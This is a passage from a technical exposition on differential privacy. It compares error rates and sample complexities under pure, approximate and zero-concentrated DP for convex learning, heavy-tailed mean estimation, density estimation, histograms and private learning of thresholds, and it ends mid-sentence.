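The lower bounds for convex learning come from the lower bounds for d averages. Suppose each record x is a list of d numbers equal to ±1/√d, so that it has length 1, and let the loss be −⟨w, x⟩ with w in the unit ball. Here L = 1 and D = 2. If the sample average x̄ has length r, the best w is x̄/r, and the excess loss of any other w is at least (r/2)·‖w − x̄/r‖². A learner with excess loss γ therefore finds a w for which

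‖r·w − x̄‖² ≤ 2rγ ≤ 2γ.

So r·w accurately estimates the d averages, and only the number r is missing. Bassily and colleagues avoid this problem by using hard datasets for which r is almost the same every time. Publishing r with Laplace noise also works, but it doubles ε.

To extend the argument to small errors, we pad a dataset of m records with n − m zeros, which have zero loss for every w, and run the learner on all n. An excess loss of γ on the padded dataset is an excess loss of γn/m on the original m records. With m = 400γn this is 1/400, and the estimated averages are off by about 0.07 per attribute, on a scale where answers are ±1. Steinke and Ullman's bound then requires m to be at least of order √(d log(1/δ))/ε, so γ is at least of order √(d log(1/δ))/(nε). (The noise on r is harmless as long as d·log(1/δ) exceeds a constant.) The 2014 lower bound lacks the log(1/δ) factor because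 it relied on an earlier fingerprinting bound without one.

This argument gives a lower bound on the loss on the sample. To extend it to new data, Bassily and colleagues treat the dataset as a population, draw n records from it with replacement and give those to the learner. The excess risk on this population equals the excess loss on the dataset. But a record may be drawn up to about 4·log(2/δ) times, and group privacy for that many copies weakens the lower bound by a factor that depends on log(1/δ). This weakening is probably an artefact of the general argument. In the hard datasets of Steinke and Ullman, each record already has about log(1/δ)/ε copies, and drawing with replacement rarely changes that number by more than a constant factor.

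For zCDP, one can prove the bound directly for random samples. The proof uses the mostly-zero populations that gave the lower bound for averages, where a fraction a of population i holds the record x_i. These records are at least 1 apart. A learner whose excess risk on population i is below a/8 must output a w within 1/2 of x_i, which identifies the population. Under ρ-zCDP this is impossible for a of order √d/(n√ρ), so the excess risk is at least of this order. Kamath and colleagues proved the zCDP bound for convex learning with the same information inequality. They limit each coordinate of the gradient instead of its length, so L is of order √d, and dividing their bound by √d gives the term in the table.

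Linear losses are an artificial test case, but the models people use are not necessarily easier. Cai and colleagues show that generalised linear models such as logistic regression are mostly no easier, at least when accuracy means the distance between the estimated and true parameters. Projected noisy gradient descent matches their (ε, δ) lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

### The logarithm cancels

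In the matched ρ, the difference of two square roots can be rewritten as a fraction:

√ρ = √(ε + log(1/δ)) − √log(1/δ) = ε/(√(ε + log(1/δ)) + √log(1/δ)).

Dividing the zCDP privacy term by the (ε, δ) privacy term therefore gives exactly

1 + √(1 + ε/log(1/δ)),

which lies between 2 and 2.42 whenever ε is at most log(1/δ). At the matched ρ, the first two rows of the table agree up to a constant.

The lower bounds also agree in the other direction. Steinke and Ullman published their theorem before Bun and Steinke defined zCDP, so the following calculation is a derivation from the theorem and not one of their results. Putting the standard conversion, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ log(1/δ)), into the bound n ≥ Ω(√(d log(1/δ))/(αε)) for d averages with error α gives

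n ≥ Ω( √d/(α√ρ) · 1/(2 + √(ρ/log(1/δ))) ).

As δ shrinks, the last factor rises towards 1/2, leaving √d/(α√ρ), the bound that Bun and Steinke proved without any δ. Since δ must be below 1/n, the factor is already close to 1/2 when ρ is small.

Numbers make the cancellation visible. For n = 10⁶, d = 10⁴ and LD = 1, fix the noise so that the algorithm satisfies zCDP with ρ = 0.0132, and convert this guarantee at several values of δ:

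| δ | ε for ρ = 0.0132 | (ε, δ) privacy term at that ε | (ε, δ) privacy term at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.94 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.00 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻¹² | 1.22 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.41 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

If the noise stays fixed as δ shrinks, ε and √log(1/δ) rise together and the privacy term doesn't change. If ε stays fixed at 1, a smaller δ requires more noise, and the term grows. The factor √log(1/δ) therefore comes from stating the guarantee at one small δ. For convex learning with bounded gradients, the (ε, δ) and zCDP bounds express the same limit on error in different privacy parameters. This depends on the problem, and it holds here because Gaussian noise is nearly optimal under both definitions, so mechanisms that satisfy (ε, δ)-DP but not zCDP can improve the error by at most a constant factor.

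The theorem covers only ε up to a constant, so the derivation works only when ρ·log(1/δ) is also below a constant. Because δ is below 1/n, ρ can be at most of order 1/log n. A fixed value such as ρ = 1/2 falls outside this range once n is large enough, and then only the direct zCDP proof applies.

### A million records and ten thousand parameters

With LD = 1, n = 10⁶ and d = 10⁴, the statistical term is 1/√n = 10⁻³. The table below gives the privacy terms for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸. Its last column gives the n at which each privacy term equals the statistical term. That n is the square of the factor that multiplies 1/n in the privacy term.

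| Guarantee | Privacy term | Equal to the statistical term at |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 10⁻⁸)-DP | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ | n ≈ 184,000 |
| zCDP, ρ = 1/2 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | n = 20,000 |
| zCDP, matched ρ = 0.0132 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ | n ≈ 757,000 |
| 1-DP | 10⁻² | n = 100,000,000 |

The first and third rows can describe the same run, yet they differ by a factor of two. This factor comes from the 2 in the standard conversion, which the (ε, δ) formula drops along with other constants. It is squared in the last column, where the rows differ by a factor of about four.

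The second row is lower because ρ = 1/2 is a much weaker guarantee than (1, 10⁻⁸)-DP, not because zCDP makes learning three times more accurate.

For noisy gradient descent, the explicit bound on excess risk is 1.73 × 10⁻³ without noise, 1.74 × 10⁻³ at ρ = 1/2 and 2.12 × 10⁻³ at the matched ρ. The stronger guarantee at the matched ρ raises the bound by about 23 per cent over the noiseless case. Under 1-DP, by contrast, the privacy term is ten times the statistical term, and the learner would need a hundred times as many records to make the two equal.

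If the loss is also strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as fast as some fixed parabola, both terms are roughly squared. The statistical term is then of order 1/n, and the privacy term is of order d·log(1/δ)/(n²ε²) under (ε, δ)-DP and d/(n²ρ) under zCDP, up to further logarithms. The (ε, δ)-DP privacy term therefore grows with log(1/δ) instead of its square root. Squaring both terms doesn't change the n at which they are equal, so the last column of the table still applies.

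## The privacy term under heavy tails and smoothness

The rates for bounded gradients depend on L, an upper bound on the length of every record's gradient, but many problems have no such bound. In linear regression with squared loss, the gradient grows with the square of the record's length, so one extreme record can have a gradient of any size. Even when L exists, it may be far larger than almost every gradient. If the gradient has length 1,000 for one person in a million and length 1 for everyone else, L is 1,000, although the root-mean-square length is only 1.4.

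Theorists therefore often limit an average instead. For some k of at least 2, they assume that the k-th power of a record's largest gradient length averages at most G_k^k over the population. G_k grows with k, from the root mean square G_2 towards L, and in the example G_4 is about 32. Under this assumption the best possible excess risk under ρ-zCDP is, up to logarithms,

G_2·D/√n + G_k·D·(√d/(n√ρ))^(1−1/k).

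*Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (Asi, Liu and Tian, 2024) gave the first algorithm to reach this rate without further assumptions. The quantity inside the power is the privacy term for bounded gradients, divided by LD. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power below 1 makes it larger, so the privacy term is larger under heavy tails.

### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent comes from the same mostly-zero populations as before, in which only a fraction a of people hold a non-zero record. A ρ-zCDP mechanism can't identify the population if a is below about √d/(n√ρ), however large the norm of the non-zero records is.

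With bounded gradients, those records have length at most L and move the mean by at most aL. A moment condition lets them grow longer as they become rarer. If their length is G_k·a^(−1/k), the k-th moment is a·G_k^k/a = G_k^k, exactly the limit, and the mean moves by

a · G_k·a^(−1/k) = G_k·a^(1−1/k).

Setting a ≈ √d/(n√ρ) gives the privacy term, with an extra factor of D for a linear loss on a set of diameter D. Kamath, Liu and Zhang prove their lower bounds this way. Under ε-DP, the populations stay indistinguishable up to a ≈ d/(nε), which replaces √d/(n√ρ) inside the power.

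Clipping achieves the same rate for mean estimation. The method shortens every record longer than C to length C, averages the records, and adds Gaussian noise. Shortening moves the mean by at most G_k^k/C^(k−1), and the noise has length about C√d/(n√ρ). The bound on the shift equals the noise length when C = G_k·(n√ρ/√d)^(1/k), and both are then G_k·(√d/(n√ρ))^(1−1/k). This C is also the length of the rare records in the lower bound.

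For n = 10⁶, d = 10⁴ and the matched ρ of 0.0132, a is about 0.00087, which corresponds to about 870 people. With k = 2, those people can move the mean by 0.03 if they all hold the same record of length 34. The table below sets G_2 = G_k = D = 1 and drops constants, so the statistical term at this n is 0.001.

| Assumption | Privacy term at n = 10⁶ | Equal to the statistical term at |
|---|---|---|
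| k = 2 | 0.030 | no n |
| k = 3 | 0.0091 | n ≈ 6 × 10¹¹ |
| k = 4 | 0.0051 | n ≈ 7 × 10⁸ |
| k = 10 | 0.0018 | n ≈ 4 × 10⁶ |
| bounded gradients | 0.00087 | n ≈ 757,000 |

When only the second moment is bounded, the privacy and statistical terms both shrink like 1/√n, so the privacy term stays (d/ρ)^(1/4) ≈ 30 times as large at every sample size. The usual rule that privacy adds almost no error once n is large enough therefore doesn't hold here.

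A weaker assumption can give a better bound, because G_k may be much smaller than L. For the population in which one person in a million has a gradient of length 1,000, the privacy term is 0.87 when computed from L, 0.16 from G_4 and 0.04 from G_2.

### A near-optimal algorithm for zCDP

Convex learning is harder than estimating one mean, because gradient descent needs a gradient at every step and clipping biases each one. Averaging over many steps reduces the noise but not the bias, so Kamath, Liu and Zhang note that a clipping length that balances the two within each step is too short. With d = 1, it gives an error of order (1/(n√ρ))^((k−1)/(2k−1)), a power of 1/3 for k = 2. They instead choose the length as if the whole privacy budget went to a single release. This adds more noise to each step but recovers the power 1 − 1/k, which is 1/2 for k = 2. In higher dimensions, their upper and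 lower bounds nearly match for strongly convex losses but leave a gap for general convex ones.

Lowy and Razaviyayn faced a different obstacle with an algorithm that also clips gradients. The bias depends on which records are in the sample, and their analysis needs the average squared bias, which involves the 2k-th moment. If only k moments are finite, they get the power 1 − 2/k, which is zero at k = 2 and gives no useful bound there.

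Asi and colleagues avoid averaging over bad samples. By Markov's inequality, a bound on the k-th moment is enough to make the bias small for most samples. The algorithm therefore splits the data into blocks, runs clipped and noisy gradient descent on each block, and picks a point close to most of the answers, which a minority of bad blocks can't move far. It repeats this in phases on fresh records, as localisation does for bounded gradients, with a penalty for moving away from the previous answer that grows 32-fold with each phase. Since each record enters only one block of one phase, every block can use the full ρ.

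With probability at least 1 − q, the excess risk is then at most a constant times

G_2·D·√(log(1/q)/n) + G_k·D·(√d·log(1/q)/(n√ρ))^(1−1/k).

Lowy's 2026 paper on pure DP and Asi and colleagues both write δ for q, the probability that the accuracy guarantee fails. This δ is unrelated to the δ of approximate DP. The factor log(1/q) inside the power comes from splitting the data into blocks. The lower bound is on the expected error and lacks this factor, though Asi and colleagues conjecture that a high-probability guarantee may need it.

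A much simpler method works for some models, such as logistic regression, where the length of a record limits its gradient. The learner can therefore tell in advance which records could have large gradients. Asi and colleagues replace every record above a length threshold with a dummy record, then run an ordinary algorithm for bounded gradients. This reaches the optimal expected error with no extra logarithmic factors.

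### Pure DP

Lowy's rate under ε-DP has the form that the packing argument predicts. With probability at least 1 − q, the excess risk is at most a constant times

G_2·D·√(log(1/q)/n) + G_k·D·(d·log(1/q)/(nε))^(1−1/k),

and a lower bound matches it except that d + log(1/q) replaces d·log(1/q). For k = 2, ε = 1, and the same n and d as in the table, the privacy term without its logarithm is 0.1, compared with 0.03 for zCDP at the matched ρ. The power shrinks the ratio between the two definitions from 11, for bounded gradients, to about 3.

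Clipped gradient descent can't reach this rate because, as with bounded gradients, ε has to cover too many steps. Lowy changes the loss instead of the gradients. For a loss f and a slope C, the Lipschitz extension is

f_C(w) = min over y of [f(y) + C·‖w − y‖].

The extended loss equals f wherever the slope of f is at most C, and its own slope never exceeds C. The algorithm minimises the average of these extended losses plus a penalty, then adds Laplace-type noise once to the minimiser, so there are no privacy losses to add up over multiple steps.

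Replacing f by f_C shifts the minimiser too far when the algorithm searches the whole allowed set, but the shift shrinks with the diameter of the region searched. Lowy releases a rough answer, draws a ball around it, and searches again inside the ball with a new C. If one region is M times as wide as the target accuracy, the next is about M^(1/(k+1)) times as wide as the target. With k = 2, a region that starts a million times as wide as the target shrinks to about 100 times, then 5, then 2. The early rounds use little of ε, so the repeated searches lose only a constant factor overall.

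A further difficulty exists only under pure DP. The noise hides the influence of one record on the exact minimiser, but a computer finds only an approximate one. An optimisation routine that stopped too early once in a billion runs would break ε-DP, whereas (ε, δ)-DP could count the probability of that failure in δ. Lowy's routine therefore stops only after verifying that its solution is accurate enough, so its running time is random, but polynomial with high probability.

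Lowy also considers converting Asi and colleagues' zCDP algorithm to (ε, δ)-DP and then applying a general procedure that turns approximate DP into pure DP. The resulting error bound is looser by powers of log(nd/ε). This approach needs a δ so small that log(1/δ) is of order d up to logarithmic factors, since otherwise the error would fall below the lower bound for ε-DP.

### The factor √log(1/δ) inside the power

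Substituting the matched ρ, whose square root is close to ε/(2√log(1/δ)), turns the zCDP privacy term into an (ε, δ) term of order

G_k·D·(√(d log(1/δ))/(nε))^(1−1/k).

The factor √log(1/δ) is now inside the power as well. At δ = 10⁻⁸ it multiplies the privacy term by about 4.3 for bounded gradients, by 3.0 for k = 4 and by 2.1 for k = 2. Undoing the increase still takes 4.3 times as many records for every k, because the sample size n and √log(1/δ) appear only as a ratio.

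The (ε, δ) rate that Asi and colleagues state has √(log³(1/δ)) instead of √log(1/δ) because they use the same δ for the privacy parameter and the failure probability. The failure probability contributes a factor of log(1/δ), and the conversion between privacy definitions contributes √log(1/δ). At δ = 10⁻⁸ the product of these factors is 79, which multiplies the privacy term by 8.9 when k = 2. The conversion alone would multiply it by only 2.1.

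For the average of a fixed dataset, the factor √log(1/δ) is necessary. This follows from Steinke and Ullman's bound, which the blog post *Private mean estimation* restates for records of length 1. Take m of their hard records, scale each to length (n/m)^(1/k), and add n − m all-zero records. The resulting dataset has k-th moment 1, and its average is (m/n)^(1−1/k) times the average of the original records. A mechanism whose error is a small fraction of (m/n)^(1−1/k) would therefore estimate the original average to within a small constant, which is impossible for m up to order √(d log(1/δ))/ε. So the error is at least of order (√(d log(1/δ))/(nε))^(1−1/k). For random samples from a population, Asi and colleagues compare their rate with the lower bound for zCDP, which doesn't cover every (ε, δ)-DP mechanism.

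### What exactly the moment assumption limits

So far the moment condition has applied to the length of a whole record or gradient. Two other conditions are common for estimating a mean μ. One requires E|⟨X − μ, v⟩|^k ≤ 1 for every unit vector v, and the other only for v along the d coordinate axes. The gap between the lower bounds for approximate and zero-concentrated differential privacy depends on which condition is used.

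Kamath, Liu and Zhang apply the moment condition along the coordinate axes, which allows one record to be extreme in all d coordinates at once. A record that occurs with probability a can therefore have length √d·a^(−1/k). The privacy term is then √d·(√d/(n√ρ))^(1−1/k) under zCDP and √d·(d/(nε))^(1−1/k) under ε-DP. The two differ by a factor of √d inside the power, as for bounded data. With d = 10,000 and ε and √ρ of the same order, pure DP requires about a hundred times as many records for the same error, and for k = 2 its error at a given n is about ten times as large.

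The condition in every direction removes this difference, at least for k = 2. Kamath, Mouzakis and Singhal show that any (ε, δ)-DP mechanism with δ ≤ ε needs at least order d/(α²ε) records to estimate such a mean with a root-mean-square error of α. Some ε-DP algorithms already match this bound, so relaxing ε-DP to (ε, δ)-DP reduces the number of records needed by at most a constant factor. The proof uses Assouad's method, which reduces estimating d parameters to d separate yes-or-no tests.

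The following population gives a bound of this size. Each person's record is non-zero with probability a, in which case it has length √(d/a) and lies along one of the d axes, chosen at random. A hidden sign for each axis determines whether the records on it are positive or negative. The second moment in every direction is 1, and the mean has length √a. Only about na/d people have a non-zero record on any one axis, so flipping its sign changes only that many records. If that number is below about 1/ε, group privacy keeps the output distribution nearly the same. This also holds for (ε, δ)-DP, provided δ is at most a small multiple of ε, because the groups are so small. Any mechanism then gets a constant share of the signs wrong, so its error is of order √a. The largest such a is about d/(nε), and setting √a = α gives n ≈ d/(α²ε).

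This problem amounts to estimating d separate averages, each of which depends on different people. Approximate DP has no advantage over pure DP for a single average, and combining the d averages gives it none here. Under the condition along the axes, one extreme record can carry information about all d signs, and Gaussian noise then has an advantage over noise that satisfies ε-DP.

The same population gives a lower bound for zCDP, where a sign stays hidden as long as na/d is below about 1/√ρ. The number of records must therefore be at least of order d/(α²√ρ), which clipping and Gaussian noise achieve. At the matched ρ, this is larger than the (ε, δ) number by a factor of about 2√log(1/δ), or 8.7 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, up to constants. The logarithm doesn't cancel as it does for bounded gradients, because the best (ε, δ)-DP mechanism can be one that satisfies ε-DP. Such a mechanism satisfies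 zCDP at ρ = ε²/2 but not necessarily at the much smaller matched ρ. The (ε, δ) lower bound of Kamath, Mouzakis and Singhal has no log(1/δ) factor, and it isn't missing one, because ε-DP algorithms achieve it.

For k = 2, the number of records that privacy requires for an error of α is of the following order, when log(1/δ) is at most d and with other logarithms dropped:

| Second moment at most 1 | ε-DP | (ε, δ)-DP | ρ-zCDP |
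|---|---|---|---|
| for the record's length | d/(α²ε) | √(d log(1/δ))/(α²ε) | √d/(α²√ρ) |
| in every direction | d/(α²ε) | d/(α²ε) | d/(α²√ρ) |
| along each axis | d²/(α²ε) | d^1.5·√log(1/δ)/(α²ε) | d^1.5/(α²√ρ) |

Kamath, Liu and Zhang leave open which conditions exactly produce a gap between pure DP and its relaxations.

### Estimating a smooth density

Smoothness assumptions also raise the privacy term to a power. Suppose each record is a number between 0 and 1, and the goal is to estimate the population's density, with error measured by the integral of the squared difference between the estimate and the true density. *About the Cost of Central Privacy in Density Estimation* (Lalanne, Garivier and Gribonval, 2023) studies densities of smoothness β, whose β-th derivative has a bounded mean square and whose values and lower derivatives agree at the two ends of the interval.

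Their estimator computes the first N Fourier coefficients of the density, adds Gaussian noise to each and sets the rest to zero. Each coefficient is an average of a bounded function of the records, so this is the problem of d averages with d = N, except that the analyst chooses N. The error is of order

N^(−2β) + N/n + N²/(ρn²),

where the terms come from the omitted coefficients, the sampling and the noise. The last term equals the first at N = (n√ρ)^(1/(β+1)). With the best N, the error is of order

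max{ n^(−2β/(2β+1)), (n√ρ)^(−2β/(β+1)) }.

The matching lower bound starts from the uniform density and adds small bumps of width h and height about h^β, at about 1/h places. Each bump may be present or absent. A bump holds a share of about h^(β+1) of the population, so adding or removing one changes about nh^(β+1) records. Under zCDP it stays hidden if this is below about 1/√ρ, which gives h ≈ (n√ρ)^(−1/(β+1)). Each wrong guess costs about h^(2β+1) in squared error, and with 1/h bumps the total is h^(2β) = (n√ρ)^(−2β/(β+1)). (The last line of Lalanne and colleagues' proof has 2β + 1 in the denominator of this exponent. That is a misprint, since their theorem and their choice of h both give β + 1.)

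As with the signs on the d axes, different people's data carry the information about different bumps. Testing one bump at a time therefore gives a stronger bound than the zCDP version of Fano's inequality, which compares densities that differ in many bumps at once. Lalanne and colleagues derive both bounds, and Fano's inequality gives only (n√ρ)^(−2β/(β+1/2)).

Privacy increases the error only when √ρ is below about n^(−β/(2β+1)). For β = 1 and a million records, this threshold is 0.01. The matched ρ for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸ gives √ρ = 0.115, which is far above it. Earlier work that kept ε fixed while n grew had concluded that privacy doesn't slow convergence.

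For (ε, δ)-DP, the privacy term in the Fourier estimator's squared error is (nε/√log(1.25/δ))^(−2β/(β+1)). With β = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the logarithm makes this term about seven times as large. Lalanne and colleagues prove their lower bound of order (nε)^(−2β/(β+1)) only for pure DP. The argument with one bump at a time extends it to (ε, δ)-DP when δ is at most a small multiple of ε, because hiding a bump involves only about 1/ε records. The extended bound still has no log(1/δ) factor.

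When the density is only known to have a bounded slope, the extra logarithm comes from the algorithm. A histogram with Laplace noise satisfies ε-DP and has a privacy term of order 1/(nε), which matches the lower bound without any logarithm, because changing one record alters at most two counts, however many bins there are. For smoother densities, changing one record can alter all N Fourier coefficients, and Laplace noise gives the weaker rate (nε)^(−2β/(β+3/2)). For β of 2 or more, these bounds therefore leave open whether an (ε, δ)-DP estimator can avoid the factor that depends on δ.

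## Histograms, thresholds and function classes

At the matched ρ, the approximate and zero-concentrated bounds for bounded gradients agree up to a constant. They differ when the answer is one item from a long list, such as the most common string in a collection of files. Approximate DP then allows algorithms that do not satisfy zCDP for any ρ, and the number of records that zCDP requires grows with the length of the list.

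### Counting values from a long list

Suppose each of n people holds one of T possible values, and a curator wants to publish how many people hold each value, with a small error even for the worst of the T counts. For strings of eight bytes, T is 2⁶⁴, and nearly all the counts are zero. If the curator adds noise to every count, a few of the 2⁶⁴ draws will be very large, and some strings that nobody holds will seem common. Under approximate DP the curator can leave the empty counts alone:

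1. Count the holders of each value that occurs in the data.
2. Add independent Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each of these counts.
3. Publish every value whose noisy count exceeds 1 + (2/ε)·log(1/(2δ)), together with the noisy count.
4. Treat every other value as having a count of zero.

Replacing one record moves one person from a value a to a value b. If both values occur in both datasets, each count changes by 1, and the noise keeps the total privacy loss within ε. The harder case is when a has a single holder, so it occurs in D but not in D′. An output that includes a is then impossible under D′, so its privacy loss is infinite. The algorithm publishes a only if the noise exceeds (2/ε)·log(1/(2δ)). This has probability exactly δ, which approximate differential privacy allows.

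For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the threshold is about 36.5. The algorithm publishes a value with 50 holders more than 99.9 per cent of the time, whether T is 2⁶⁴ or infinite. It needs on the order of log(1/δ)/ε records, or about 18 with constants dropped.

These stability-based algorithms release an exact answer only if a noisy check indicates that changing a few records would not alter it. In *Private Learning and Sanitization*, Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer (2014) use a version by Smith and Thakurta that picks the highest-scoring option from a list. It adds Laplace noise to the gap between the best and second-best scores. If the noisy gap exceeds a threshold of order log(1/δ)/ε, the algorithm releases the winner without further noise, and otherwise it releases nothing.

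Stability-based histograms of this kind don't satisfy zCDP because their privacy loss is infinite with positive probability. No zCDP algorithm can remove the dependence on T. If each of T datasets consists of n copies of a different value, an accurate histogram reveals which dataset was used, so the packing lemma requires n to be at least about √(log T/ρ).

Gaussian noise with variance 1/ρ on all T counts satisfies ρ-zCDP, since replacing a record moves the list of counts by a distance of √2. The largest of T such draws is about √(2 log T/ρ), which is only √2 times the lower bound. Bun and Steinke thus established that Θ(√(log T/ρ)) records are necessary and sufficient. Under ε-DP the number is Θ(log T/ε). With constants dropped, the numbers are:

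| Possible values T | 1-DP | (1, 10⁻⁸)-DP | zCDP, matched ρ = 0.0132 | zCDP, ρ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ | 11 | 11 | 29 | 5 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 44 | 18 | 58 | 9 |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 177 | 18 | 116 | 19 |
| infinite | impossible | 18 | impossible | impossible |

For the shorter lists, zCDP at the matched ρ needs more records than 1-DP. This is possible because 1-DP implies zCDP only at a much larger ρ.

When T is above 1/δ, the matched zCDP number is about 2√(log T/log(1/δ)) times the (ε, δ) number. This factor grows with T, so no constant can cancel it. The weaker guarantee ρ = 1/2 only moves the crossover to T ≈ 2²⁵⁶.

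If the curator tolerates an error of αn in the worst count, both requirements rise in proportion to 1/α. For α = 0.01 and T = 2⁶⁴, they are roughly 1,800 records under (1, 10⁻⁸)-DP and 5,800 under zCDP at the matched ρ.

When T is infinite, no single sample size lets a zCDP mechanism find every value, but a mechanism can still find some. It can give each value t a weight w_t in advance, with weights that add up to 1, and publish t only if its noisy count exceeds roughly √(2 log(1/w_t)/ρ). False discoveries then stay rare, even over infinitely many values. But the number of holders needed to publish t grows without limit as w_t shrinks, so if longer strings get smaller weights, they need more holders.

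### A Gaussian mean with no known range

The same obstacle arises when estimating the mean μ of a normal distribution with variance 1 from n records, where μ could be any real number. Without privacy, the sample average is within about 1/√n of μ. A private average first requires a rough centre around which to clip the records, and finding that centre is a histogram problem.

If the line is cut into bins of length 1, some bin holds at least 34 per cent of the population wherever μ lies. With 150 records, that bin contains about 51 on average, well above the threshold of 36.5, so the stability-based histogram usually returns a bin near μ. A clipped, noisy average of the records then has an error of order 1/√n + 1/(nε), up to logarithms. Under approximate DP, not knowing the range therefore requires only a fixed number of extra records, of order log(1/δ)/ε.

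Under zCDP, take T possible means that are 10 apart. The inequality for random samples, with the distance between populations set to its maximum of 1, shows that any private guess of the mean is wrong with probability at least

1 − (ρn² + log 2)/log T.

Since T is unbounded, this probability can be arbitrarily close to 1 for any n, so no zCDP mechanism can locate μ. *Not All Learnable Distribution Classes are Privately Learnable* (Bun, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) gives this family as the simplest natural example that is learnable without privacy but not under pure DP.

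The problem is solvable under zCDP for any finite range. If μ lies between −R and R, a Gaussian histogram finds the right bin with order √(log R/ρ) records. For R equal to a billion standard deviations, that is about 40 records at the matched ρ, ignoring constants, and squaring R multiplies the number by only √2. An analyst working under zCDP must therefore assume some range, but can make it very wide with few extra records.

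Approximate DP can make an estimation problem impossible too. The main example of Bun and colleagues has d coins with unknown biases, where d can be any whole number. A fraction α/2 of the records report the results of all d coins, and the rest report the result of one randomly chosen coin. Without privacy, order 1/α³ records are enough for any d, because the complete records reveal all the biases at once. A private mechanism can't rely so heavily on a few records. A fingerprinting argument shows that under (ε, δ)-DP, with δ at most of order 1/n, the number of records must grow at least like √d, so no finite sample works for every d, and the same holds for zCDP.

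### Point functions and thresholds

In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, an unknown target function from a known class labels each point x in a domain of T points as 0 or 1. The learner receives n labelled examples, with points drawn from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 1 − β, it must return a function that mislabels at most a fraction α of new points from that distribution. The target makes no mistakes, so a function's error equals its excess risk. A proper learner must return a function from the class, while an improper learner may return any function.

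Without privacy, the sample complexity for fixed α and β is proportional to the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A point function labels a single point 1 and all others 0. A threshold function on an ordered domain labels every point below some position 1 and the rest 0. Both classes have VC dimension 1, so a constant number of examples is enough to learn either one without privacy. Under ε-DP, the exponential mechanism can pick a function that fits the sample well, but this takes a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the size of the class, here about log T.

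A proper learner for point functions solves a histogram problem. If all n records are copies of the point x with label 1, the learner has to return the function for x. Packing gives lower bounds of order log T examples under ε-DP and order √(log T/ρ) under zCDP, and adding Gaussian noise to the counts achieves the zCDP bound. Beimel and colleagues instead use the stability-based algorithm, counting how often each point appears with label 1. Only the target point can have label 1, so every other count is zero and the gap between the top two counts equals the top count. Order log(1/(βδ))/(αε) examples are enough for any T. If the target point is rare, almost any point function is accurate.

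An improper learner avoids the dependence on T even under pure DP. Before looking at the data, it draws a list of random functions, each labeling every point 1 with probability α/4. A random function labels the target point correctly with probability α/4, and at least half the time, the other points it labels 1 have total probability at most α/2. So a list of order log(1/β)/α functions very likely contains an accurate one, and the exponential mechanism can choose from it. The number of examples needed depends on the length of the list, not on T.

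This works even when the domain is all the natural numbers. But *The Limits of Differential Privacy in Online Learning* (2024) proves that pure DP fails for the same class when an adversary chooses each example after seeing the learner's earlier predictions. Approximate DP succeeds in this setting.

Thresholds are harder because many of them can fit a sample equally well, so none wins by a large gap. Beimel and colleagues create a gap by first estimating a length J such that some interval of length J contains many examples with each label, while no interval half as long does. The learner divides the domain into intervals of length 2J, and again into intervals of length 2J shifted by J. One of these intervals contains the whole interval of length J. Since labels switch from 1 to 0 only once, no other interval in the same division contains both labels. The interval therefore wins by a large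 gap, and the stability-based algorithm returns it. The learner then divides it into four parts of length J/2, and one of the five thresholds at the edges of these parts is accurate.

To find J, the learner only needs to consider powers of two, of which there are about log T. These options are also ordered, so the learner can solve the smaller problem in the same way. Each round reduces the number of options to its logarithm. The number of rounds is log* T, the number of times the base-2 logarithm must be applied to bring T down to 1 or less. It is 5 for both T = 2⁶⁴ and T = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

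The first algorithms needed a number of examples exponential in log* T. By 2020 the upper bound was of order (log* T)^1.5, and *~Optimal Differentially Private Learning of Thresholds and Quasi-Concave Optimization* (2022) reduced it to log* T up to lower-order factors. *Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions* (2015) proved a lower bound of order log* T for proper learners, and Alon, Livni, Malliaris and Moran extended it to improper learners in 2019. Because this lower bound grows without limit as T increases, thresholds on an infinite domain cannot be learned even under approximate DP.

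Under zCDP, a binary search with Gaussian noise learns thresholds. At each step it compares the number of 1s above the current midpoint with the number of 0s below it. There are about log T steps, so each gets ρ/log T of the privacy budget and needs noise of order √(log T/ρ). *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) gives a version that tolerates occasional wrong steps, with an error of O(√(log(T/β)/ρ)) records. For fixed α and β, order √(log T/ρ) examples are therefore enough.

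A packing argument shows that this is optimal for proper learners. For each position x, take a dataset in which half the records are the point just below x with label 1 and half are the point at x with label 0. Only the threshold at x fits this dataset. An improper learner could return a function that alternates between 0 and 1 along the domain, which fits half of these datasets at once, so the lower bound for improper learners needs a different argument. *Sample Complexity Bounds on Differentially Private Learning via Communication Complexity* (Feldman and Xiao, 2014) proves that improper learners also need order log T examples under pure DP, and this result extends to zCDP through the representation dimension.

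### Littlestone dimension and approximate DP

The Littlestone dimension of a class measures how many mistakes someone can be forced to make when predicting the labels of a function in the class one at a time. It is defined using binary trees in which each node is a question about the label of one point, and the two answers lead to different next questions. The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every possible sequence of answers agrees with some function in the class. For thresholds on 2^d points, binary search gives a tree of depth d. For point functions the dimension is 1, because one answer of "yes" identifies the function.

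A class has an (ε, δ)-DP learner exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite, provided that δ shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. Alon, Livni, Malliaris and Moran proved that a finite dimension is necessary, and Bun, Livni and Moran proved that it is sufficient. Thresholds on the real line have infinite Littlestone dimension, although their VC dimension is 1.

The first general learner needed a number of examples doubly exponential in the Littlestone dimension d. Later work reduced this to about d⁶ and then to d⁵. In October 2026, Moran and Yan (2026), in *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes*, proved that every class with Littlestone dimension d ≥ 1 has an (ε, δ)-DP learner, for ε up to 1, with sample complexity

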